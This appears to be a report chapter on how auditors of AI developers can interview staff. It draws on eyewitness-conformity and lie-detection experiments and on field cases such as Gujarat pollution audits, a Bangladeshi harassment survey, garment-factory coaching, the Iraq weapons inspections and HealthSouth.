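Ito, Barzykowski and colleagues (2019), in *Eyewitness Memory Distortion Following Co-Witness Discussion*, ran a similar experiment with 486 people in ten countries. Each pair worked together on questions that led them to discuss conflicting details, and then each person took a test alone. In all ten samples, participants often gave an answer they had heard from their partner but had not witnessed. This was especially likely when they had not disputed the partner's claim at the time.

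The effect is therefore well established, but 71 per cent is not an estimate of how many engineers would change their account after talking to a colleague, because the researchers had arranged for each pair to have something to disagree about. Colleagues who saw the same thing may have no such disagreement.

In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues give three reasons why an honest witness may repeat what another has said. Suppose an engineer remembers that a safety test finished on Tuesday, and her team lead says it was Monday. She may say Monday because correcting him would be awkward. She may think he is more likely to be right because he ran the project. Or, after some weeks, she may come to remember reading the results on Monday.

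A private interview mainly helps with the first of these, because she no longer has to contradict him to his face. It helps much less with the other two. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment that compared answers given in secret with those given in public and found a large conformity effect in both.

Asking people how they know something helps only partly. In another experiment in the same review, participants went back over their own accounts and marked anything they remembered hearing from their partner but not seeing. They marked about half of the details they had wrongly recalled, and thought they had seen the other half themselves.

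Confident witnesses can also spread their errors to others. The review *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which pairs looked at a storybook of 21 pictures showing a crime. The culprit had an accomplice in one version and acted alone in the other. After talking, most pairs agreed on whether there had been an accomplice, and the account of the person who had been more confident at the start tended to prevail. Two other studies in the review found that friends and romantic partners influenced each other more than strangers did. Interviews with members of a close team may therefore be less reliable if the team has a self-assured leader.

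Auditors who stress how much an interview matters may make staff more likely to go along with other people's wrong answers. In an experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, a confederate, someone working for the researchers who pretended to be a participant, gave a wrong answer. Participants who thought the police and courts would use their answers were less likely to go along with the confederate when the task was easy, but more likely to when it was hard, apparently because they wanted to be right and did not trust their own memory. Audit interviews are probably closer to the hard task, because much of what an auditor asks about happened months ago.

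Disagreement between witnesses can also make their later accounts less precise. Rechdan, Hope and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of co-witness discussion on confidence and precision in eyewitness memory*, showed 92 people a crime video and had a confederate confidently agree with their answers, disagree or give no reaction. The people he contradicted gave fewer precise details on a later test, even though they took it alone and it covered different questions. Their confidence did not fall correspondingly. An engineer whose colleague corrects her in the morning might tell an auditor that afternoon that something happened "some time in spring" instead of "the second week of April".

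### When discussion helps

Talking between witnesses can also remove mistakes. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018) interviewed 75 pairs of strangers three times about a 70-second video of a car chase. The first and last interviews were always separate. In the second, a third of the pairs were interviewed separately again, a third jointly, and a third jointly after being told to listen to each other and build on what the other said.

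For a fair comparison, the researchers pooled what the two members of each separated pair had said and counted any shared detail once. In the second interview, the joint pairs gave fewer correct details than the pooled individuals, an effect psychologists call collaborative inhibition. The joint pairs left out 21 per cent of the correct details they had given earlier, against 11 per cent for people who were interviewed alone again. One explanation is that each person retrieves memories in their own order, and a partner's interruptions disrupt it.

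However, the joint pairs also made fewer errors, and the first interview had already captured most of what they left out. The table gives the average totals per pair over the first two interviews. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Second interview | Correct details | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate again | 57.6 | 14.7 | 80% |
| Joint, no instructions | 55.0 | 12.0 | 82% |
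| Joint, with instructions | 53.9 | 11.4 | 82% |

When the second interview was joint instead of separate, pairs reported about three fewer correct details and about three fewer errors. Only the difference in errors was statistically significant, and only when the researchers compared all three groups at once. With 25 pairs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of correct details. The analysis of the first two interviews was also exploratory, and when the third interview was included, the groups no longer differed significantly in errors.

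Two earlier experiments by Vredeveldt's group support the finding on errors. One of them, *When discussion between eyewitnesses helps memory*, also interviewed people alone before and after a joint interview, this time about a violent event on video. In both experiments, joint pairs made clearly fewer errors than separated pairs and recalled about as many correct details. Thorley (2018) cites two other studies of memory for crimes in which groups recalled less than individuals whose separate answers were pooled. The evidence on whether joint interviews lose information is therefore mixed, but the evidence that they reduce errors is somewhat stronger.

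Some pairs do much better than others. In the 2018 experiment, pairs who acknowledged, repeated, rephrased and added to each other's statements reported more, as earlier studies had also found. This might be because good listening helps memory, or because people who remember more have more to respond to. Comparing pairs who received the instructions with pairs who didn't could have shown which explanation was right, but the two groups behaved much alike. An auditor who opens a joint interview by asking everyone to listen carefully shouldn't expect the request to help much.

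### Pairs who agree on a lie

Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003), in *Partners in crime*, found that the accounts of lying pairs matched better than those of truthful pairs. Interviewers questioned each member of ten truthful pairs and ten lying pairs twice about an alibi. Many people would expect the reverse, taking matching accounts as a sign of honesty and differences as a sign of lying.

This makes sense if the liars learned one story and repeated it. Two people who really had lunch together noticed and forgot different things, and never had to agree on a version. An auditor who rewards consistency may therefore rate the best-prepared staff highest.

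The experiment had only 20 pairs, and later work complicates the result. In a doctoral thesis on true and false alibis, Sakrisvold (2022) concluded that whether honest and lying pairs differ in consistency seems to depend on how noticeable the details are and how researchers measure consistency. Suppose two engineers each give 20 details about a meeting, with five details in common and no contradictions. They would look inconsistent if we counted shared details, but perfectly consistent if we counted contradictions. An auditor should record both, since contradictions are usually more worrying than details that only one person mentions.

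In *Deception among pairs* (Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson, 2003), 120 students tried to tell lying pairs from truthful ones, with modest accuracy. According to *Outsmarting the Liars: Toward a Cognitive Lie Detection Approach*, five decades of research have shown that people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour and speech, because the signs are usually faint and unreliable. The article suggests asking questions that are harder for liars than for honest people.

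### Questions that a prepared account does not cover

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) studied pairs who had either eaten lunch together in a restaurant or pretended they had. Interviewers questioned each person alone. They began with the usual opening questions, which liars could expect, then asked less predictable ones about where things were and in what order events happened. They also asked each person to draw the restaurant's layout.

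Vrij and colleagues predicted that liars' answers would match less well than honest people's, but only on the unexpected questions, and the results supported this. They could correctly classify up to 80 per cent of participants by how well the answers to those questions matched, and drawings worked particularly well. The 80 per cent figure comes from the best of several measures, so an auditor should expect to do worse.

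This result is consistent with the 2003 finding of better-matched alibis, because liars can match closely on what they have rehearsed and then diverge when they have to improvise. An auditor learns more by comparing how well accounts match on rehearsed and improvised answers than by measuring overall agreement.

Researchers have tried several ways of making questions unexpected. *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers* paired each predictable question with another on the same theme that required a change of perspective in time or space. CREST's *The Unexpected Questions Technique*, a guide from a British research centre on security threats, distinguishes questions about outcomes from questions about process. The guide cites a study in which liars gave more detail than honest people about outcomes and less about process. The table adapts these ideas to a team that says it completed a safety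 review before releasing a model, though nobody has tested the examples on engineers.

| Type of question | Example for an AI audit |
|---|---|
| Expected | Did the review finish before the release? |
| Spatial | Please sketch the route a test result took from the test system to the person who approved the release. |
| Temporal | Which result arrived last, and what were you doing while you waited for it? |
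| Process | How did the team decide who would rerun the failed test? |
| Change of perspective | Please start from the release and go backwards through that week. |

An unexpected question is useful only if an honest participant could answer it. If the auditor asks about the colour of a slide, everyone will guess or say they can't remember, and differences between their answers won't indicate dishonesty. Simultaneous interviews work better for these questions because a participant who has heard one can tell the others about it.

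Unexpected questions do not always help interviewers detect lies. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus on a network computer and others planned to install a presentation program. Interviewers stopped them before they could start and asked about their intentions. The liars' answers were no less plausible or detailed than the honest ones, and the unexpected questions only made everyone's answers longer. Those participants lied alone, so the interviewers could not compare one account with another, as Vrij and colleagues did and as an auditor with several interviewees can.

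A more serious limitation for AI audits is that the lying pairs in the restaurant experiment had to invent a whole lunch, whereas employees who want to hide something can usually describe real meetings and tests and leave out one result. Their sketches of the approval process could be accurate and match each other because they did follow that process. Unexpected questions work well for exposing a review that never took place, but much less well for exposing an omission from a real one. To find omissions, an auditor still needs records and has to happen to interview someone willing to mention what is missing.

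### Interviewing liars together

In *Collective interviewing of suspects* (2012), Vrij, Jundi and colleagues interviewed 21 truthful and 22 lying pairs in what they describe as the first deception experiment on joint interviews. Truthful pairs interrupted and corrected each other more than lying pairs did, and added more to each other's accounts.

Vernham, Vrij and colleagues (2014), in *Collective Interviewing*, followed this with an experiment based on immigration interviews. They recruited 24 real couples who lived together and 22 pairs of friends who pretended to be couples. All of them had about half an hour to prepare and knew they would be interviewed together. On average, real couples asked each other more questions than the pretend couples did (15.8 against 9.4), reminded each other of more things (3.8 against 0.9) and finished each other's sentences more often (5.9 times against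 1.1). Whether they could have expected the question made no clear difference.

The experiment is based on the idea that people who live together share the work of remembering. For example, one keeps track of dates and the other of names, and they turn to each other to fill the gaps. A pair with an invented past has no shared memories to retrieve this way, and may also avoid interrupting each other because they think it looks suspicious.

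Finishing each other's sentences was the best single cue, correctly identifying 83 per cent of the real couples and 91 per cent of the pretend ones. It would be less reliable in practice, because lying pairs would be rarer than in the experiment, where they made up about half of the total. If an auditor interviewed 100 pairs of engineers, of whom five were lying, a cue this accurate would flag four or five lying pairs and about 16 honest ones, so more than three quarters of the flagged pairs would be honest. A weaker cue, how often partners asked each other questions, would have classed nearly half of the real couples as liars.

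The experiment also confounded lying with whether the pair lived together. Vernham and colleagues found no link between the cues and how long a couple had been together, but they acknowledge that they should have included friends who told the truth. Two honest engineers from different teams might never finish each other's sentences, and a junior engineer sitting next to her manager might not dare to finish the manager's.

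Joint interviews are therefore unsuitable for deciding which employees are lying, but they may still show whether people can reconstruct an event together or only take turns reciting it. If one person does all the talking, an auditor could use another technique that Vernham and colleagues mention, in which the interviewer chooses who speaks and makes the other partner take over every 20 seconds. The interval should probably be longer when interviewing someone as senior as a company's chief scientist.

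### From student witnesses to engineers

Witnesses' reasons for conforming probably apply well to AI developers' staff. Engineers on one team know each other, will work together next week and often have good reason to trust a colleague's memory over their own. They also have far more time to talk than participants who spend an hour in a laboratory. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories*, a study of witnesses who talked online, indicates that people can conform without meeting. If staff discussed an incident on Slack, the messages might at least show an auditor who told whom.

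The same problem has occurred in real investigations. Three employees were in the shop when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One confidently remembered a second man. After talking with this employee, the other two also remembered a second man, and the police mounted a costly search for somebody the FBI now believes was another customer. In the investigation of the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando, one of 16 witnesses picked out the suspect at a line-up and then shared a taxi home with some of the others. Another passenger, who hadn't felt able to identify anyone at the line-up, was afterwards "95% sure". A court later overturned the suspect's conviction.

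The figures carry over much less well. Odinot (2008), in *Eyewitness memory of a supermarket robbery*, points out that experiments lack the surprise, stress and personal involvement of real events. AI audits usually differ from robberies too, because staff are describing months of technical work, much of it routine, rather than a brief, frightening event. They may confuse one training run with another, an error that people who watched a single 70-second video could not make. The delays in the experiments were often only minutes, whereas an auditor may arrive six months later, when staff have had more time to forget and to pick up details from others that they mistake for their own memories.

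The conditions for lying would also be different at an AI company. Vernham's participants had half an hour to prepare and could win £5, and none of these experiments included a boss who told the participants what to say. An employer might have weeks to prepare its staff, a legal department to help, and control over everyone's careers. The employees would have more to lose than the participants did, which could make them more careful or more nervous.

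Unlike the experiments' participants, engineers have logs, code and messages. This makes memory errors less harmful, because an auditor can look up whether a test finished on Monday or Tuesday. The experiments are least informative about questions that records can't settle, such as why an objection failed, because they mostly scored memory for facts such as the colour of someone's hair.

Discussion may help engineers more than it helped strangers who had watched the same clip. One engineer may know how the team trained the model and another may know why it chose the tests, so each can supply facts the other never knew. Vredeveldt and van Koppen also cite research in which some groups of airline pilots helped each other remember aviation scenarios. Pilots are more like engineers than students are, though the comparison is loose.

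### Separate accounts first, joint discussion afterwards

Vredeveldt and van Koppen tentatively recommend that police interview witnesses separately and then together. The experiments suggest roughly the following order for an AI audit, though some steps have less support than others.

1. The auditor interviews each person alone, as early as possible, and writes down the account before showing them any document or telling them what anyone else said. The experiments on conformity support this step strongly, and courts exclude witnesses from one another's testimony for a similar reason. Holding back documents is partly an inference. Gabbert and colleagues report that people also absorbed false details from a written account, though less often than from a person.
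2. In the same interview, the auditor asks how the person knows each important fact, and whom they have discussed it with. Wright and colleagues recommend that police ask about discussions. The answers will miss some borrowed memories.
3. Unexpected questions come next, in the same form for everyone. The restaurant experiment supports this for invented events. Using it on technical work is an inference.
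4. Only then does the auditor bring people together to sort out differences, inviting them to dispute each other's claims. There is moderate evidence that this removes errors among honest pairs, and almost none for groups of five or ten.
5. Each person gets a short private conversation afterwards, in case they agreed to something in the meeting that they don't believe. In the car-chase experiment, a third interview added little that was new, so the case for this step rests on social pressure and not on memory.

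The auditor should keep the first accounts rather than replace them with the agreed version. If four people say Monday and one says Tuesday, and all five say Monday after the meeting, the fifth may have realised her mistake or given in. The joint pairs in the car-chase experiment dropped correct details as well as errors, so a change of mind in a meeting does not prove that the first answer was wrong.

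The effect on liars of interviewing witnesses separately and then together is less clear, because Vernham and colleagues interviewed their pairs only together and the pairs in the restaurant experiment were interviewed only apart. After separate interviews, colluding employees know which questions caught them out and could agree on better answers before the joint meeting. An auditor who suspects coaching should therefore compare the separate accounts before that meeting and give very little weight to any agreement reached there.

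Joint discussion also carries a risk that did not arise in the laboratory, where participants had no employer to fear. If an engineer has privately said that her manager ignored a warning, raising the contradiction between her account and others' in front of her colleagues may reveal that she talked. The auditor can use a joint meeting to establish when a test finished or how a training signal worked, as in the misunderstanding at Anthropic in 2025. The auditor should investigate an allegation against someone who would be in the meeting through further private interviews and a search of the records.

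## Field evidence from other inspected workplaces

Auditors and inspectors have long questioned people who may fear their employer or government, including factory workers, weapons scientists and accountants. In two field experiments, researchers changed auditors' incentives or protected workers' answers and measured the effect. The remaining evidence comes from case reports, which can show how a safeguard fails but not how often.

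### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the likely cost of taking all the measurements, so auditors were probably skipping some.

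Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, and they moved about half of these, picked at random, to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
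- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent.

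Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from more honest firms joining the experiment. This suggests that an AI auditor's good record under one set of terms may not carry over to another.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

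The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor paid from a central fund if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor hoping for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient if the plant could choose its auditor. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that this pay mattered, but a comparison over time is weaker than a randomised one. The Gujarat results therefore support a common fund for AI auditors only if somebody other than the developer also assigns the auditors and checks their work.

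Central payment would change little for METR, which takes no fee. Random assignment would do more, because a developer could no longer decline to invite a critical auditor back. But it would be hard to arrange, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year.

The old system failed to keep auditors independent. We can learn little about separation from the experiment, because the auditors' main task was to measure pollution, not to question staff. It would also be harder to check interviews by repeating them, as was done with the pollution readings, because an employee may simply repeat their first answer. But a second auditor could show a random fifth of interviewees the notes of their interviews and ask whether anything was missing. This would catch an interviewer who had softened what staff said,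 which is otherwise very hard to detect.

### Deniable answers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a way to give workers deniability. Interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They called outside working hours, at a time when the worker expected some privacy.

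Some workers simply answered yes or no. For others, the system kept every yes but changed a fifth of the noes to yes, and the interviewer explained this before asking. If the answers leaked, a supervisor who saw "yes" beside a worker's name could not be sure that she had accused him.

Researchers can still work out how many people complained. Suppose 10 of 100 workers answer yes. The system changes 18 of the 90 noes to yes, so it records 28 yeses. Researchers subtract the 20 per cent that would appear even if nobody complained, then divide by the 80 per cent of answers that the system leaves alone. This gives (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10 per cent.

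The table shows the results after this correction.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with deniable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Giving workers deniability nearly quadrupled reports of physical and sexual harassment. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out the question about which team the worker belonged to had a clear effect overall.

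All the workers, including those who answered directly, spoke by phone to an outsider away from the factory. If the additional reports were true, about three quarters of the workers willing to report sexual harassment when they could plausibly deny having done so would have stayed silent in an ordinary private interview. Even when an auditor keeps the manager and the company's lawyer out of the interview, staff may share only a small part of what they would say if they felt safe.

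Nobody observed the supervisors independently, so some of the additional reports may have been false. Boudreau and colleagues made two checks. First, they asked everybody another sensitive question directly, and workers who had heard about the deniable method were no more likely than the others to answer yes, so the explanation doesn't seem to have made them more trusting in general. Second, about 9 per cent of workers using the deniable method misunderstood at least one part of it, but the increases were still 3.6 to 3.8 points when the researchers counted all these workers' answers as no. Neither check rules out deliberate false accusations. The method also works only if workers believe that the system changes answers as promised.

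The results also show why insisting on corroboration can be a mistake. Where at least one surveyed member of a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that another did was only about 8 per cent. A company that waited for two complaints would have missed most of the affected teams.

An AI auditor would have far fewer people to survey. At the invented developer, four of the 40 employees know that it concealed a failed safety test. If the system gives each no a 20 per cent chance of being recorded as a yes, it will record about eight yeses on average when all 40 employees answer no, though anywhere from three to 13 would be unsurprising. If the four who know answer yes, the expected total rises only to about 11, so the auditor could easily miss their reports.

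The auditor could instead pick exactly eight employees at random in advance and record a yes for each, whatever they answer. A ninth yes would show that somebody had really answered yes. If all four answered yes, the chance that at least one of them was outside the chosen eight would be over 99.9 per cent. Boudreau and colleagues fixed the number of changed answers in a similar way, and warn that this gives workers less protection if the data leak. The auditor would also have to know what to ask. They would learn only that the matter deserved more investigation, not whom to speak to next.

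### Coaching before factory audits

Many clothing brands rely on social audits, in which an outside firm inspects a supplier's working conditions and interviews workers. In Radio Free Asia's *Thailand's auditing industry fails to protect migrant workers* (2025), a garment worker in the Thai border town of Mae Sot, using the alias Shwe Lin, said her factory selected workers in advance and rehearsed the questions and answers. She said workers had to lie about sick days, holidays and overtime.

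In Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), workers at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar described how employers and recruiters deceived auditors, including by coaching workers, falsifying documents and hiding people they appeared to employ unlawfully. *Textile workers offered cash before audits* (Mathews, 2015) reports that managers at two Chinese manufacturers offered workers money for "model" answers.

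The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion* calls coached interviews "very common". That may be right, but these accounts can't establish how often coaching happens. Transparentem found deception at most of the sites in the investigations it had disclosed since 2019, but it looks for labour abuses, so it presumably doesn't choose factories at random.

Some workers may lie even without a threat from their manager. Transparentem found that some feared their factory would lose customers if the audit went badly. Others fear being singled out. In the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'*, one person says colleagues lost their jobs after telling auditors the truth.

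Social auditors often have conflicts of interest, according to Human Rights Watch, which drew on the experience of 20 current or former auditors. But a more independent auditor would not necessarily get better answers. In its *Better Factories Cambodia*, which examined a factory monitoring programme linked to the International Labour Organization, workers complained that managers coached them no matter who was coming, including government officials and the programme's own monitors. Many wanted a better way to report factory problems off-site.

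Some experienced auditors prefer to interview workers off site. They told researchers for Human Rights Watch's *Sexual Harassment in Garment Factories* (2019) that good interviews were hard to conduct on site, even though they picked the workers at random. A manager can easily see who goes into the interview room and how long she stays. Off site, the manager may not know about the interview, and the worker has more time to think after any briefing.

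The Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, interviews workers off site with the help of local worker organisations. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* draws on the Consortium's investigations to criticise commercial audits. Comparing those investigations with commercial audits can't isolate the effect of interview location, because suppliers and brands don't commission or pay for the Consortium's work. The Bangladeshi experiment suggests that many workers will stay silent even off site if they aren't confident that their answers will be safe.

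AI auditors could adopt off-site interviews at almost no cost. An engineer could speak from home on her own phone and keep the call off her work calendar. If she uses a company laptop, her employer may be able to see whom she called, even if no manager was present.

### Iraqi scientists in 2002 and 2003

In November 2002, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone they wished in private. The inspectors could choose the location, inside or outside Iraq, and exclude Iraqi officials. They worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which covered nuclear weapons, and UNMOVIC, which covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's official examination of the war, inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003.

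Many Iraqi scientists would not agree to private interviews with UN inspectors. UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (2002) describes one of the first interviews, at Baghdad Technical University. The IAEA picked an office at random and used no cameras or recorders, but the scientist asked for an Iraqi witness. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reports that UNMOVIC later asked 13 people for private interviews and got none. Others wanted a recording, and one biological scientist came alone but rejected UNMOVIC's terms, as UN News (2003) reported.

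Iraq reportedly discouraged scientists from giving private interviews but relented under pressure by mid-February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. By 18 February, UNMOVIC had interviewed only three scientists privately and without a tape recorder, Reuters reported. On 7 March, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that it had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week.

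UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes two long private interviews, one of about four hours with a senior scientist and one of two and a half hours with a missile expert. The UN said publicly only that the interviews covered relevant issues, so outsiders can't tell how much the inspectors learned. Blix thought interviews were useful despite their shortcomings, but said it was difficult to protect people inside Iraq from undue influence.

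The refusals were easy to misread as signs of concealment. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, cited Iraq's obstruction of private interviews as part of his case that it was hiding banned weapons. After the invasion, a long American-led search found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, so many of the scientists who refused may have had no hidden weapons to reveal. A scientist with nothing to disclose could still want a witness or a tape, because after a private interview he couldn't prove to the Iraqi government that he had kept quiet.

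An AI engineer might ask for a company lawyer for the same reason, especially if her employer had recently dismissed somebody over contact with outsiders. An auditor shouldn't take the request as a sign that she is hiding something. A recording that only she and the auditor hold might help her if she later has to defend herself, but her employer could press her to hand it over.

In Iraq, the main problem was separation rather than independence, since the inspectors worked for international bodies. For most of the period, the scientists could not count on separation from their government, and the inspectors could not protect them from retaliation inside Iraq. Interviews abroad might have helped, but Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that Blix resisted American pressure to seek defectors and said that his inspectors would not "abduct anybody". An AI auditor can more easily reach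 people beyond the employer's control by interviewing former staff.

### HealthSouth's accountants

Accounting staff at HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation clinics, deceived their auditor and overstated the company's profits by roughly $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2002. According to the complaint that the Securities and Exchange Commission filed in March 2003, senior accounting staff held what they called "family meetings" to decide which false entries would close the gap between the company's real earnings and Wall Street's expectations.

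The staff had learned that their auditor, Ernst & Young, questioned new equipment at a clinic only above a certain value, so they kept each invented purchase below that amount. When the auditors did ask about one purchase, the staff altered a genuine invoice from another clinic and handed it over as proof.

Separate interviews with the "family" might have caught some contradictions, but its members had years of practice and a forged document to support their story. The auditors could have learned more by asking someone outside the group, such as the manager of a clinic that had supposedly bought the equipment. The conspirators could coordinate their own answers far more easily than they could control what staff in hundreds of clinics said. If an AI developer's auditor suspects that a safety team has agreed on a story, they could question the engineers who run the computing hardware. Those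 engineers may know whether a test took place without knowing why it matters.

Ernst & Young also received a warning from Michael Vines, a former HealthSouth bookkeeper, who emailed the firm in 2002 and named accounts he thought suspicious. The firm looked into his warning but did not uncover the fraud. This suggests that getting someone to talk is of little use if the auditor then relies on the company's explanation.

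The agreement broke down in March 2003, when Weston Smith, a senior executive and former chief financial officer, went to federal prosecutors. Everyone who had served as the company's chief financial officer pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of the criminal fraud charges in 2005, but a judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The risk of prison gave executives a strong reason to cooperate, and no voluntary AI auditor can give the staff it interviews that reason.

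The main failure was that staff could coordinate their answers and the supporting documents. Ernst & Young's independence was also questionable, because in 2001 it earned more from other work for HealthSouth, including checks on the cleanliness of its clinics, than from auditing its accounts. That doesn't prove the fees made it less sceptical. Fear of retaliation may have silenced junior staff, but the senior participants in the fraud had more reason to fear prosecution.

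### How AI developers differ

The table compares what went wrong in the five cases.

| Case | Independence | Separation | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Failed, as plants chose and paid the auditor | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bangladeshi phone survey | Largely secure, though the company was a partner in the research | Interviews were private, but workers could have talked beforehand | Many workers apparently lacked confidence in it until their answers were deniable |
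| Social audits | Often weak, but managers coached workers for independent monitors too | Failed where managers coached workers | Failed, according to some workers |
| Iraq | Not the main problem | Failed for most of the inspections | Inspectors could not provide it inside Iraq |
| HealthSouth | Questionable | Failed, as staff agreed on false entries | Unclear for junior staff |

AI developers' staff are much better placed than most of these workers to risk their jobs. An experienced engineer who loses her job can probably find another quickly, whereas a migrant worker in Mae Sot may have few alternatives. But the engineer may also lose unvested shares, work she cares about or, if she is a foreigner, her right to stay in the country. The fear that Mikita Balesni described among his former colleagues at OpenAI suggests that people with good outside options can still be afraid.

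Few people know about any one decision, so an auditor can often interview all of them in one day. But the employer can also guess more easily which of them talked.

Staff who own shares have a financial stake in a favorable audit, as did the garment workers who feared their factory would lose its customers. But a favorable audit might make an engineer rich, while it might only let a garment worker keep her job.

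Digital records are the AI auditor's main advantage. A garment worker may have no document to show that her supervisor threatened her, but an engineer's account of a failed test can often be compared with logs, code and messages from the same week. However, a company asked to supply the records may alter them, as HealthSouth did with an invoice. The auditor should therefore search the original systems itself where possible, and otherwise test whether the company has handed over everything relevant, as METR did with the agents' messages in August 2026.

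An auditor can also protect an employee who mentions a record, such as the log of a failed test, by citing the record and leaving her out of the report. Downloading the logs of many tests at once, preferably before the interviews begin, makes it harder for the employer to tell who talked, as routine requests for records do.
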